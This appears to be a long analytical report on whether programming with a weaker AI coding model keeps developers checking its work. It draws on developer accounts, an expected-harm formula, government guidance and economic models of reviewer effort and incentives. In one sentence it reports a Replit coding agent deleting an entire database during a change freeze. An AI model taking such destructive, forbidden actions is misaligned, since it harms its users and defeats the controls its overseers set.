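# Matching model capability to task risk: whether a less capable model can be safer for supervised programming

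## The argument for programming with a weaker model

Some software developers choose to program with an AI model that is weaker than the best one available to them. They say the weaker model helps them debug and reason about code but makes too many mistakes to work alone, so they keep checking its output and maintain the skills needed to do so. Other developers, and companies that sell the models, advise using the strongest model because it gets more right and needs less correction. Both groups want software with fewer faults, but they disagree about which combination of developer and model produces it.

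### Coding assistants and model tiers

A coding assistant is a program that uses a large language model to help people write software. Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, explains how this works in Claude Code, a coding assistant from the AI company Anthropic. The program combines the developer's message, the conversation so far and any files in use into a single request. A server splits that text into small pieces called tokens, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The server adds a likely one to the text and repeats the computation, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 passes. The probabilities depend on numbers called weights, which are set during training and don't change in response to anything a developer types afterwards. Pasting in a new library's manual therefore affects the next answer but doesn't permanently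 change the model. Switching to another model sends the same request through a different set of weights.

The software around the model determines what happens to the text. Hackaday's *Revisiting Using AI Coding Assistants* (2026) points out that ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot are strictly speaking front ends, which developers can reach through a web page, a code editor or the command line. In completion, the editor proposes the next few words or lines as the developer types, and the developer accepts or ignores them. In chat, the developer asks a question, reads the answer and copies over whatever seems useful. A coding agent edits files and runs commands in a loop. Some of its output is structured instructions, such as one to read a certain file. The surrounding program carries out each instruction and feeds the result into the next request, until the model reports back. By then the agent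 may have changed a dozen files that nobody has looked at. Willison, a programmer who has long blogged about these tools, writes that agents now submit most changes to his projects as pull requests, which are bundles of proposed edits.

AI companies usually sell several models at once. In late 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* lists four tiers. The top one, Claude Fable 5.2, costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output. Opus 5.5 costs half as much, and Sonnet 5.5 costs a quarter as much. Haiku 5.5 starts at $0.10 and $0.50, and Anthropic recommends it for high-volume jobs such as sorting and routing messages. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given time. Here, a smaller model means a cheaper and less capable alternative. It can be a lower tier from the same company, an older release, or an open-weight model, whose weights anyone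 may download.

A model is weaker only relative to the others available at the time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and Opus 5.5, one tier down, scored 45.5%. The previous top-tier model, Fable 5.1, scored 32.4%. A developer who chose Opus 5.5 over Fable 5.2 therefore still had a better coder, by this measure, than the best one Anthropic offered before.

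According to the same Anthropic page, Fable 5.2 can work on loosely defined engineering problems for days and coordinate hundreds of subordinate agents. Frontier models are weaker where no program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that when the AI evaluation nonprofit METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two strongest, met the research group Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on tasks from Epoch's work.

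### Capability, autonomy and checking

Arguments about weaker models easily run together three things that a developer can set separately.

Capability means how often a model produces correct work without help, and how hard the tasks can be. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that its test tasks are self-contained and well specified, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with the code. A two-hour task by this measure is one that a new hire could do in two hours, and someone who already knows the project might need much less time.

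Autonomy is how much an agent may do before a person must approve or review its work. Checking effort is the time and attention a person spends looking for the model's mistakes. The detection rate is the share of those mistakes that the person finds, and an undetected error is one the person misses. In supervised programming, the developer understands and checks the model's work before relying on it, whereas in unsupervised delegation the developer accepts the result without a real check.

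In July 2025 antirez, the programmer who created the database Redis, told developers to use only frontier models for code and to avoid agents altogether. They were to copy code by hand between their terminal and the model's web page, which would guarantee that they followed every step. This advice combined high capability with almost no autonomy. By mid-2026 antirez considered reading AI-written code line by line "mostly pointless" with the newest models, and preferred to spend the time testing and asking the model how its design works. For Redis itself, antirez still reads everything, out of respect for its users. Testing is also a form of checking, so the new advice shifts the effort as much as it reduces it.

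Claude Code has an "effort" setting next to the choice of model. Hallie explains that it controls how many files the model reads, how much it verifies and how far it continues before returning to the user. At low effort, the model tends to ask for missing context instead of working it out. A developer who wants more interruptions can therefore get them from the strongest model by lowering the effort setting, though this also makes the model less thorough.

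### What the developers report

Lyton makes the fullest case in *Get Smart With Stupid Models*, having done almost all personal coding for six months with small open-weight models. Many assistants offer a plan mode, in which the model lists its steps before writing code. Lyton says a large model's plan reads as if a senior engineer had written it, so the user no longer feels the need to work through the problem. A small model's plan is visibly shallow, misses things and fails at the first objection, so the user has to do the thinking. Lyton writes the plan by hand and then has a small model criticise it. On one project, a data synchronisation engine, the model flagged the assumption that the chosen database could handle the write load. A quick test costing $0.14 in tokens showed that it could not, which Lyton reckons saved weeks.

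Lyton also concedes that the same practices give better output with a frontier model, and uses Opus, a large model, at work every day. Lyton claims only that a small model forces this discipline on its users, who would otherwise have to supply it themselves. Even so, using a weak model did not by itself lead to close checking. Lyton let the agent work unsupervised on prototypes and a marketing site, and checked its work where the stakes were higher.

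Bobby Digital, in *I've Started Using Dumber Models on Purpose*, sees the benefit earlier in the work. Opus 4.5, the strongest model this developer had, would turn a half-formed request into working code within seconds, and the developer then had to defend design decisions in meetings that nobody had consciously made. The mid-tier Sonnet needed a precise request, and writing one meant settling the design first. Bobby Digital now drafts and restructures code with Sonnet but returns to the strongest model for exploring a codebase, review and debugging, because it catches things the developer misses. This division of tasks doesn't fit well with the usual argument, in which the weaker model is the debugging companion.

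In *How to enjoy programming in a world of AI*, a third developer, Trott, describes moving from Claude Code to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek because it cost about a fiftieth as much. The new model made more errors, and Trott had to step in more often. Trott had felt like a bit player with Claude, but spotting mistakes and suggesting improvements made the work feel like programming again. However, Trott's projects use AllSpeak, a scripting language close to English that Trott designed, and Trott credits the language with making the code easy to follow. Someone reading a large program in an unfamiliar language might get the same errors without noticing them.

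The idea predates these models. In *Use Worse Tools*, written as DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, Ford preferred an earlier DeepSeek model to Claude because its "seams" showed. The DeepSeek model lost track of the task and of where code was located, and it got stuck in loops. By working around these faults, Ford learned how such models lose information over a long session and how to restate the context at each step.

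These are personal reports. None of the four developers gave two models the same task and counted the mistakes that got through, and people who publicly recommend a habit are mostly those it suited. The developers say they gained understanding, a share in the work, and pleasure, but their reports don't show whether their software has fewer faults as a result.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, defends the stronger model at least as confidently. In a description of his workflow reported by VentureBeat, he said that he used Opus 4.5 for everything because it needs less steering and is "almost always faster than using a smaller model in the end". Bobby Digital was uneasy about the same model, and both were comparing it with Sonnet. The two accounts can both be true, since Cherny was describing how long it takes to reach a finished result, and Bobby Digital how well a person could explain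 the result afterwards. Cherny also works for the company that sells the model, and some of his sessions fail. According to InfoQ (2026), he runs ten or more at once and abandons 10 to 20% of them when something unexpected happens.

One comparison, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), is an experiment rather than testimony. Researchers randomly assigned people to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, meaning it trains an existing model further. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. This is good evidence that people get more done with the stronger model on a task where success is measured by how fast a program runs, but advocates of weaker models are worried about faults that such a measurement doesn't reveal.

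### Cost and speed

Developers also have reasons to use small models that are unrelated to human attention. Trott's first two weeks with DeepSeek cost $0.46. Lyton complains that Anthropic stopped covering third-party coding tools under its subscriptions, and prefers not to depend on a supplier that can suddenly change its terms. Some employers allow only older models.

Even the savings are uncertain. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* advises customers to start with the most intelligent generally available model, arguing that it often needs fewer attempts and so costs less per task despite its higher price per token. Hallie makes the same point about hard, many-step work, but adds that the smaller model saves real money on routine work without losing quality. Anthropic gains when customers choose expensive models, but customers can easily check its reasoning against their own bills.

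Cost and speed are separate reasons to choose a weaker model, and a developer who picks a small model to stay within a budget doesn't need a theory of why people check its code. The argument examined here has to hold even if both models cost the same and answer equally fast. Ford had saved only about $30, and Bobby Digital says that price is not the motive.

### The five premises

Without the anecdotes, the argument needs five claims:

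1. People check a stronger model's work less.
2. The lost checking outweighs the stronger model's gain in accuracy.
3. A weaker model's failures are easier to notice.
4. Delegation erodes the skill that checking needs.
5. Choosing a weaker model is a better remedy than restricting what a strong model may do.

The first premise is that people check a stronger model's code less carefully. This may be a sensible use of time if the model is more accurate. It becomes over-reliance when people accept the model's output more often than its accuracy on the task justifies. If people instead read both models' code with equal care, fewer mistakes will normally remain in the stronger model's code, because it starts with fewer. The weaker model could then be safer only if its mistakes were much easier to spot.

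A hypothetical example shows how much the second premise requires. Suppose the stronger model makes a mistake in 5 tasks out of 100 and the weaker one in 20. A developer who finds 80% of the weaker model's mistakes lets 4 through. To do worse with the stronger model, the same developer would have to find fewer than 20% of its mistakes. Even with no checking, only 5 of the stronger model's mistakes would get through, so the weaker model could not be safer if the developer found 75% or fewer of its mistakes. When the two models are closer in accuracy, a modest drop in attention is enough for more mistakes to get through with the stronger model. If the second premise is false, people may well become careless with strong models and still ship better software. The example also treats all mistakes as equally serious. In practice, task risk, meaning how much harm an undetected error can do, how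 widely it spreads and how hard it is to undo, differs greatly between a marketing page and a payment system.

Extra checking finds anything only if the third premise holds. Ford's list of seams supports the premise, since a model stuck in a loop is hard to miss. Lyton's experience is mixed evidence. The small model was writing in Elixir, a language new to Lyton, and kept switching between atoms and strings, two ways of labelling data. Both versions passed the tests. Atoms stay in memory for as long as the program runs, so code that keeps creating them from outside data can eventually crash the system. Lyton noticed the inconsistency but could not work out what it meant without a separate tutoring session with a model, and admits to sometimes being unable to tell whether the code is right or wrong.

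Anthropic's guidance gives further reason for doubt. Hallie mentions cases in which a smaller model is "confidently wrong" however much context it receives, and Anthropic warns that starting with a smaller model makes it harder to distinguish the model's failures from faults in the user's own setup. If the third premise is false, the developer reads more code, with more errors in it, and is no better at finding them. A developer who gives up strong models altogether also loses their help with reviewing code. antirez expects reviews by Fable and GPT-5.6 to find many more errors in a change to Redis than antirez's own reading will.

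The fourth premise is that delegating work to a model erodes the programmer's skill, which matters beyond the current task. Boykis (2026), in *We should be more tired than the model*, describes finishing a session with an agent with all the outward signs of having written code but none of the mental work that normally goes with it. narthur, in *AI for Coding*, prefers coaching from the model to finished code, because people who let it do what they cannot do never learn to do it and are less able to work on the code later. narthur expects the case for collaboration to weaken as the tools become reliable, but not to disappear for someone who wants to learn or to know a project deeply. If delegation does not erode skill, the argument for a weaker model rests only on a comparison of errors on the current task. If it does, a weaker model helps preserve skill only to the extent that people delegate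 less to it, since someone who accepts its code unread gets no practice either.

Even if all four of these are true, the conclusion could still fail, because a developer might keep the strong model and limit how it is used. Boykis does this. The remedies in her post include writing the first version herself and asking the agent to review it, making each suggested change by hand, and not using the agent until she has spent twenty minutes on the problem. The hand-copying that antirez recommended in 2025 and narthur's coaching are also limits of this kind. If such limits work as well as a weaker model does, they are the better choice, because the developer keeps the strong model's accuracy. Lyton already concedes that a disciplined user gets better output from a frontier model.

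The fifth premise therefore assumes that people will not keep to limits they set themselves, but that if they use a weaker model, its frequent failures will keep them engaged in the work. Yet choosing a weaker model is also a self-imposed limit, and a developer with access to a stronger one can lift it by changing a setting. Ford, who had praised staying one step behind, was tempted to ignore the much better R1 when it came out, but was using it before the post was finished.

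## What "safer" means for a programming task

The earlier example of a 5% and a 20% error rate counted the mistakes that got past the developer. It treated all mistakes as equally serious and assumed that both models produce the same amount of code. A usable definition of safety has to drop both assumptions. Here, the safer of two models for a given task is the one that leads to less expected harm from undetected errors:

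expected harm = number of changes × error rate × (1 − detection rate) × loss per error

A change is a piece of work that the developer accepts or sends back, such as one pull request. "Expected" means averaged over many repetitions. A team whose expected harm is $500 a month may lose nothing for eleven months and $6,000 in the twelfth.

In *I still care about the code* (2025), Birgitta Böckeler of the software consultancy Thoughtworks calls programming with AI "constant risk assessment" and weighs nearly the same factors: the impact of a failure, its probability and the chance of noticing it. The formula also includes the number of changes, because a tool that doubles a developer's output also doubles the opportunities for error.

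### Volume, errors and detection

The number of changes tends to grow as developers get used to the tools. At the UK's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra, 2026), interactions with AI tools rose about 13-fold between October and June while active users rose 11-fold, so each user made roughly a fifth more requests. The amount of code can also grow much faster than its value. In *Agentic Code Review*, Addy Osmani summarizes data from the analytics company GitClear as showing four times the code for about a tenth more value. Part of that gain may exist because stronger developers were more likely to use AI.

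The error rate is the share of changes that still contain a mistake when they reach the developer, after any tests the model has run. It depends partly on the model, but Böckeler also considers how hard the problem is and whether the model has the right context. A frontier model that isn't given information about how a project stores its data may well make mistakes more often than a smaller model that is.

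The detection rate depends on what the developer checks against. *When the green check proves the wrong thing*, a post on the Institution of Engineering and Technology's website, warns that tests, summaries and documentation can all rest on the same untested assumption as the code. If a model misunderstands a refund rule and then writes both the refund code and its tests, the tests will pass. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and test software, therefore requires some check independent of the model as a condition of automation, and ranks deterministic and formal checks highest.

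The reviewer's understanding of the system also matters. Spinellis points out in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that programmers working without AI have to understand an unfamiliar system before they can change it. Someone reviewing an AI-written change that has passed its automated tests can approve it without that understanding.

These factors affect one another. If a team has a fixed number of hours for review and the number of changes doubles, each change gets half the time, and the detection rate will probably fall. *AI Coding Assistants* (2024), by the French and German cyber security agencies (ANSSI and BSI), says that a team that becomes more productive needs a matching increase in its capacity for quality assurance. A developer may also check less because the model is more accurate, which is the first premise of the argument for weaker models.

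### What an undetected error costs

The loss per error is where task risk enters the formula. It has four parts.

Severity is how bad the damage is where it occurs. A misaligned button annoys a visitor, while a wrong dose calculation can injure a patient. Reach is how far the damage spreads, which engineers often call the blast radius. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring the work of AI agents, weights blast radius most heavily among its secondary risk factors for coding, because one edit can spread through build, deployment and data systems.

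Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the damage, and how quickly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats it as the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". The insurance paper scores irreversibility from 0 to 1. Reading a file scores 0, editing a file under version control 0.10, and editing one without version control 0.60. Deleting something that can be restored scores 0.70, and a destructive command 0.95. These scores are defaults, not measured losses, and an organisation can change them if, for example, it has good backups. They also describe only the action, not its consequences. A developer can revert a faulty edit to a payment system in seconds, but customers it has already overcharged still need refunds.

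The fourth part is how soon a failure shows. Code that crashes at once does little damage, while a fault that silently corrupts records does more each day. Böckeler, quoted in *Coding expertise with vibes*, considers poor maintainability the most insidious kind of fault because the code works, and somebody finds only weeks or months later that it is hard to change.

### The break-even point

In the earlier illustration, 4 in 100 of the smaller model's changes contain an undetected error. The frontier model makes errors in 5 in 100 changes. If the developer has come to trust it and catches only 10% of those errors, 4.5 in 100 changes contain an undetected error. The smaller model is then safer, by one undetected error in every 200 changes.

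If both models do the same task and their errors are equally serious, the loss per error is the same on both sides and cancels out. With equal numbers of changes, and *d* as the detection rate for the frontier model, the frontier model is safer when

0.05 × (1 − *d*) < 0.04

which means when *d* is above 20%. If the developer makes twice as many changes with the frontier model, the left side doubles and *d* has to exceed 60%. If the frontier model's error rate is below 4%, it is safer at equal volume even when nobody checks its work. At double volume its error rate would have to be below 2%.

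| Share of the frontier model's errors caught | Undetected errors in 100 changes | Undetected errors in 200 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 10 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 9 |
| 20% | 4 | 8 |
| 60% | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 1 | 2 |

The smaller model's figure is 4 in 100 changes. A developer who caught the same share of errors from each model would let through a quarter as many from the frontier model, and half as many even if it produced twice as many changes.

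Whether the extra changes should count against the frontier model depends on what they are. If the team would have written those features later anyway, the fair comparison is harm per feature, and the threshold goes back to 20%. If nobody would otherwise have built them, the harm is additional, but so is any benefit. The case against the frontier model is clearest when it writes twice as much code for a single feature, because the risk grows and the user gains nothing.

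The threshold also depends on how far apart the models are. Suppose the smaller model erred on 8% of changes instead of 20%, and the developer still caught 80% of its errors. Only 1.6 errors per 100 changes would get through, and the developer would have to catch more than 68% of the frontier model's errors for that model to be safer. Switching to a slightly weaker model could improve safety if the developer caught a much larger share of its errors than of the frontier model's, but a small difference in accuracy gives little reason to expect that.

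### Four tasks

When a learner asks a model to fix a loop that skips the last item in a list, the loss per error is close to zero, and this dominates the result. A mistake affects one exercise on one laptop, and the learner can undo it and will probably see the wrong output within seconds. Beginners may be poor at spotting errors in the model's explanation, but this has little effect on the result because it is multiplied by such a small loss. The learner needs to be able to fix the next loop alone, which the formula doesn't include.

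The detection rate matters most for changes to login code. Suppose a model rewrites the password reset feature and the emailed link keeps working after its first use. Users can still reset their passwords, the obvious tests pass, and the fault stays hidden until somebody exploits it. By then it may have exposed every account. The change might be only three lines long, which is why the IET post advises reviewers to judge changes involving identity, money or data deletion by the impact of a failure rather than their size.

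These stakes affect how much the choice of model matters, but the error and detection rates determine which model is better. In the illustration, the models differ by half an undetected error per 100 changes. That difference costs $50 if each undetected error costs $100, and $500,000 if each costs $1 million.

Adding a reviewer doesn't necessarily change which model is safer either. Defra's *Security* guidance requires a second reviewer for security-critical code. If that person finds half of the errors the first reviewer missed, 2 errors per 100 changes get through with the smaller model and 2.25 with the frontier model. Fewer errors would get through with the frontier model if the review procedure were strict enough to find the same share of errors in either model's code. High stakes can therefore favour the stronger model if they lead a team to check code thoroughly whichever model wrote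 it.

A migration of a live database changes the structure or content of data that people are using. It happens once, so volume hardly matters. The size of the loss matters most, and it depends mainly on whether the team can restore the data. Suppose an undetected error costs $1 million without a backup and $10,000 with one. At the illustrative error rates, the expected harm without a backup is $40,000 with the smaller model and $45,000 with the frontier model. With a backup, it is $400 and $450 respectively. The backup reduces expected harm by a factor of 100, while changing the model alters it by about an eighth. Rehearsing the migration on a copy of the database would help with either model by exposing errors before they affect the live data.

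A throwaway prototype involves many changes, but each error causes almost no loss. O'Reilly notes that Andrej Karpathy, the AI researcher who popularised the term "vibe coding" for programming without looking at the code, recommended it mainly for weekend projects. Checking this code closely would waste time, and the frontier model's higher output is an advantage. But if the team keeps the prototype and it gains real users, the loss per error rises, and nobody has reviewed the hundreds of changes already in it.

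### Where the formula misleads

The harm per error cancels out of the break-even calculation only if both models' errors are equally bad. Review removes the mistakes that are easy to see, so the relevant figure is the average harm of the errors that remain. A frontier model might make fewer typing-level mistakes and leave mainly design faults, which are hard to repair. If its undetected errors do twice as much harm as the smaller model's, the threshold rises from 20% to 60%, just as it does when volume doubles. If volume doubles as well, the threshold rises to 80%, and the developer would have to check the frontier model as successfully as the smaller one to break even. The smaller model's undetected errors could also be the more harmful ones, since a weak model can misunderstand the design too.

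Average loss is a poor measure of risk when rare disasters are possible. A 1% chance of losing $1 million and a certain loss of $10,000 have the same expected value, but a small company may survive only the second. Small risks also add up over many changes. If one change in a thousand destroys something irreplaceable, the chance of at least one such loss over 500 changes is about 39%. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted an entire database during a freeze meant to prevent changes to the live system, according to ISACA's *A new era of app development*. Its users could have learned little about that risk from how often the agent's ordinary edits were correct.

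Several recent frameworks avoid averaging for this reason. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores AI systems on twelve dimensions, including reach, persistence and reversibility, and bases the risk tier on the highest score. An autocomplete tool averages 1.17 but is placed in the medium tier because two of its scores are 2. A decision-support system that totals 17 and an autonomous agent that totals 28 are both in the third tier because each scores 3 on at least one dimension. The *Vibe-Coding Risk Radar*, a developer's open-source tool, also bases its rating on the worst dimension. *Recursive Governance* (2026) rates impact by the greatest harm an incorrect output could cause and treats autonomy as a separate factor.

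Such ratings are good for identifying tasks that need protection but less useful for choosing between two models, because the worst possible outcome of a database migration is much the same whichever model writes it. It makes sense to first rule out unacceptable outcomes, by withholding access or making the action reversible, and then compare models on the expected harm that remains.

The formula describes one period at a time, so it is harder to account for changes in skill. Suppose a developer who starts using the frontier model can catch 30% of its errors. Then 3.5 in 100 changes contain an undetected error, fewer than with the smaller model. If a year of delegation reduces the detection rate to 10%, the figure rises to 4.5 and the smaller model would do better. A one-week trial would have favoured the frontier model. The example assumes that skill declines with the frontier model and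 holds steady with the smaller one, which the fourth premise has to establish.

### Official advice on fitting tools to risk

Government guidance from 2025 and 2026 mostly recommends matching review, access and autonomy to the risk of the task. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (2026) contrasts a prototype that uses no sensitive data with an authentication tool that handles secrets, and calls for more review, testing and approval as the risk rises. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which gives advice from cyber security agencies in five countries, is stricter about agents. It recommends using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and extending their access and autonomy in stages. For high-stakes actions, it calls for a person's approval in addition to agreement among several agents.

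The US state of Maryland's *AI Governance Card* (Abiola and Maffeo, 2026) explicitly ties risk to autonomy. It rates single-line completion as the lowest risk, because the developer reviews constantly, and coding agents as high risk. It notes that developers may trust AI suggestions because they look sophisticated, which is close to the concern that motivates using weaker models. It recommends scepticism and labelling AI-written sections during review, but does not suggest a less capable model. Its risk levels would be the same for a weak agent and a strong one with equal permissions.

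The Home Office's *SEGAS-00020 Use AI*, a British standard updated in March 2026, likewise sets no rule about capability. It requires human approval before any AI-assisted code reaches production and tells teams to plan for failures that are not obvious when introduced.

The British government's *AI Insights* guidance on coding assistants, updated in December 2025, tells developers to "use the simplest model to meet your needs", citing speed and energy use. Its separate safety advice is that developers should commit only code they understand, have a colleague review it, and keep assistants away from direct deployment to production.

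Defra's *Choosing Models*, a February 2026 guide that the department has since replaced, was more detailed. It recommended lightweight models for autocomplete, mid-range models for unit tests and well-specified functions, and advanced models for complex debugging and security analysis. It advised developers to start with a mid-range model and move to an advanced one only if the results were not good enough. The reasons were again cost, delay and environmental impact. Neither source gives closer human supervision as a reason to choose a weaker model, and Defra recommended advanced models for security analysis.

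Defra's guide matched models to the difficulty of the task, which is different from its risk. The password reset change is a short, well-specified function, which the guide would have assigned to a mid-range model, yet an undetected error there could expose every account. A large refactoring of an internal prototype would have called for an advanced model, although errors there could do little harm. Difficulty mainly affects the error rate, so a team that chooses a model by difficulty still has to decide how carefully to check the result.

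## Why a more accurate assistant can reduce checking

The break-even calculation assumed detection rates and did not explain why a developer would check a frontier model's work less. Since 2020, economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models in which people choose how hard to check. In most of them, a person who correctly weighs the time and effort of checking against its benefits checks a more accurate assistant less. Whether this reduction in checking cancels out the gain in accuracy depends mainly on how quickly checking finds errors and whether people know how good the assistant is.

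### The price of effort

The simplest version involves one decision. A person can accept the assistant's answer or work the problem out alone. A correct result earns a reward, a wrong one brings a penalty, and working alone takes effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that a rational person accepts the answer whenever

P(assistant is right) ≥ P(person is right) − effort cost / (reward + penalty)

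Suppose the effort is 1, the reward is 6 and the penalty is 4. The last term is then 0.1, so a person who would be right 90% of the time accepts the answers of an assistant that is right 80% of the time. This is over-reliance, but the person hasn't misjudged anything, because the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort. If the reward and penalty were ten times as large, the gap would shrink from ten percentage points to one. It would disappear only if the effort were zero.

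Holstein and colleagues then tested whether pay could change this behaviour. They had 180 people classify distorted images with an AI's advice, and everyone could earn at most £1.80. One group received 6 pence for every correct answer. A second received 3 pence, plus a 3-pence bonus for any image they solved themselves. A third received 3 pence plus a 6-pence bonus, with the bonus limited to images where the AI's confidence was low. The targeted bonus reduced over-reliance and improved results, while the blanket bonus led people to pursue the extra money even when this made them less accurate. People therefore do adjust their effort in response to pay, at least on short and simple tasks.

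In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) worked out what this means for an employer choosing an AI. The employer wants to know which of several projects is worth doing. An employee who puts in effort *e* finds out with probability *e*, and the AI finds out with probability *E* at no extra cost. If both fail, nobody starts a project and the payoff is zero.

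When the AI has the final say, the employee's effort matters only in the cases where the AI finds nothing, which is a share 1 − *E* of the total. If the employee gains 1 from a successful search and effort costs *e*²/2, the best choice is *e* = 1 − *E*. A better AI therefore gets less human effort. If employer and employee also agree about which project is best, the employer ends up with a good project with probability

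*E* + (1 − *E*)²

This value is 1 with no AI, 0.75 when the AI succeeds half the time, 0.84 when it succeeds 80% of the time, and 1 again when the AI is perfect. An employer who can't get a perfect AI would therefore do better with none. Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer may rationally choose an AI that is less reliable than the technology allows, because people put in more effort when the AI is less reliable.

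The example is extreme because the employee never fails when working alone. Under the same equations, if the employee would succeed alone 60% of the time, an AI does harm only while its own success rate is below a third. If the employee would succeed alone half the time or less, a more reliable AI always helps, so the argument for an unreliable AI is strongest for experts.

This model also differs from programming in that its AI either finds the answer or reports that it has none. A coding assistant nearly always produces some code, and the developer has to work out whether it is wrong. The equations describe a person's incentive to think independently, which precedes any attempt to detect errors.

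Athey and colleagues also suggest a remedy other than a weaker AI, which is to give the employee the final say. The employee then works harder, as long as the employee and the AI favour different projects. If the AI succeeds 80% of the time and its preferred project is worth half as much to the employee as the employee's own, effort is 0.6 when the employee decides and 0.2 when the AI does. Athey and colleagues describe the danger as falling "asleep at the wheel". Fabrizio Dell'Acqua later tested this idea on 181 recruiters, as Collins (2024) recounts in *Human-AI collaboration*.

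### Paying for attention

Employers usually can't see how carefully someone has reviewed work, but they can see whether the result was right and reward that. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that such rewards become more and more expensive as AI improves. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational firm might respond by limiting or delaying its use of advanced AI, relying on the AI entirely and accepting occasional failures, or preferring a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

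Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, generalise the result. The AI makes an error with probability *p*, and a reviewer who puts in effort *e* catches it with probability *q*(*e*). The final output is right with probability

1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*))

In their worked example, a reviewer who exerts effort *e* detects an error with probability *q*(*e*) = *e*, and effort costs *e*²/2. Suppose the employer pays *R* for each correct result. Extra effort changes the result only when the AI has made an error, which happens with probability *p*, so each extra unit is worth *pR* to the reviewer. The reviewer increases effort until its marginal cost, *e*, equals *pR*. To get a detection rate of 80%, the employer must pay 0.8/*p* per correct result, which is 4 when the AI errs in 20% of tasks, 16 when it errs in 5%, and 80 when it errs in 1%.

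The reviewer's effort costs only 0.32 in each case. The reward has to be so much larger because the employer pays it for every correct result, including those the AI would have got right without review. With an error rate of 1%, those make up at least 99 of every 100 correct results.

Yin and colleagues prove that this holds generally for pay that rises linearly with accuracy, where sustaining any given level of effort costs at least a constant times 1/*p*. More elaborate rules, such as a bonus for an entirely correct batch, may be cheaper. If the reviewer is indifferent to risk, the lower bound on payment under any rule based only on accuracy grows with the logarithm of 1/*p*. When the error rate falls from 20% to 1%, 1/*p* rises twentyfold, while its logarithm slightly less than triples. The payment still grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero, but this bound is much weaker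 than the one for linear pay.

Both results assume that the employer can't charge the reviewer for mistakes. In the same illustration, a fine of 16 for each error that gets through has the same effect on effort as a reward of 16 for each correct result. At a 5% error rate and 80% detection, the reviewer would pay an average of 0.16 per task in fines. Covering the fines and the effort would cost the employer 0.48 per task, compared with nearly 16 under the reward. Few employees would accept such a contract, but developers who run their own products are already in a similar position, because they bear the losses when those products fail. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, by De Chiara, Manna and Singh, reaches the related conclusion that making the operators of AI systems legally liable for harm can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor those systems.

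As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. The employer secretly replaces the AI's output with a wrong answer in a small share of tasks and pays the reviewer a bonus for each one caught. Reviewers know that some tasks contain planted errors, but not which. If 5% of tasks are planted and each catch earns 16, the reviewer in the illustration again chooses a detection rate of 80%. The bonuses cost 0.64 per task on average whether the AI errs in 20% of the other tasks or in 0.1%, because the reward for attention no longer depends on the AI's own mistakes. Ordinary spot checks don't have this effect, since the AI will have got most of the checked tasks right.

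The employer can make the planted tasks by altering correct outputs or by reusing real AI mistakes that somebody has already corrected. Altering outputs is easy to do in large numbers but may produce errors unlike the AI's own. Real mistakes are harder to recognise, but the supply is limited. A software team could put an old bug back into a proposed change and record it so that nobody merges it by accident.

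A method that combines planted tasks with careful selection of what to label cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% in simulations based on a political survey and about 70% in simulations based on protein data. Yin and colleagues assumed in those simulations that reviewers respond to incentives as the equations predict, so the savings don't show how real reviewers would behave or whether they would come to resent the practice.

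Planting errors is an alternative to choosing a weaker model, since both give the reviewer more mistakes to find. But the team knows where the planted errors are and can remove any that the reviewer misses, whereas a weaker model's additional mistakes may reach users. Solo developers would need a tool to plant the errors, since they would know where to find any they planted themselves.

Bastani and Cachon's work suggests another way to reduce the attention that checking requires. Wharton advises organisations to favour AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people can then concentrate their checking on the weak ones. A smaller model has this advantage only if developers can tell in advance where it will fail.

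### Working by hand, delegating and checking

A person with a better assistant may also stop doing the work personally. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, include this choice. The worker decides what share *d* of tasks to give to the AI and how much effort *s* to spend checking its output. If the worker finds an error, the worker redoes the task by hand. The overall success rate is

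(1 − *d*)*p*w + *d* *p*a + *d*(1 − *p*a) φ(*s*) *p*w

where *p*w and *p*a are the success rates of the worker and the AI, and φ(*s*) is the detection rate. The three terms cover tasks that the worker does by hand, tasks that the AI gets right, and AI errors that the worker catches and repairs.

For any given amount of checking, the worker's payoff changes linearly with *d*. A worker therefore delegates every task if delegating one brings a gain, and none if it brings a loss. Workers either do everything by hand, delegate everything and check it, or delegate everything without checking. A tiny change in ability can move a worker from one of these to another.

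Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a worker who succeeds in 75% of tasks by hand and an AI that succeeds in 65%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. A fairly fast worker also loses 1 for each task done by hand. If the paper's measure of this worker's checking ability is 0.35, the worker does everything by hand. At 0.36, the worker delegates everything, checks it, and catches about 35% of the AI's errors. The better checker therefore succeeds slightly less often, in 74.3% of tasks instead of 75%.

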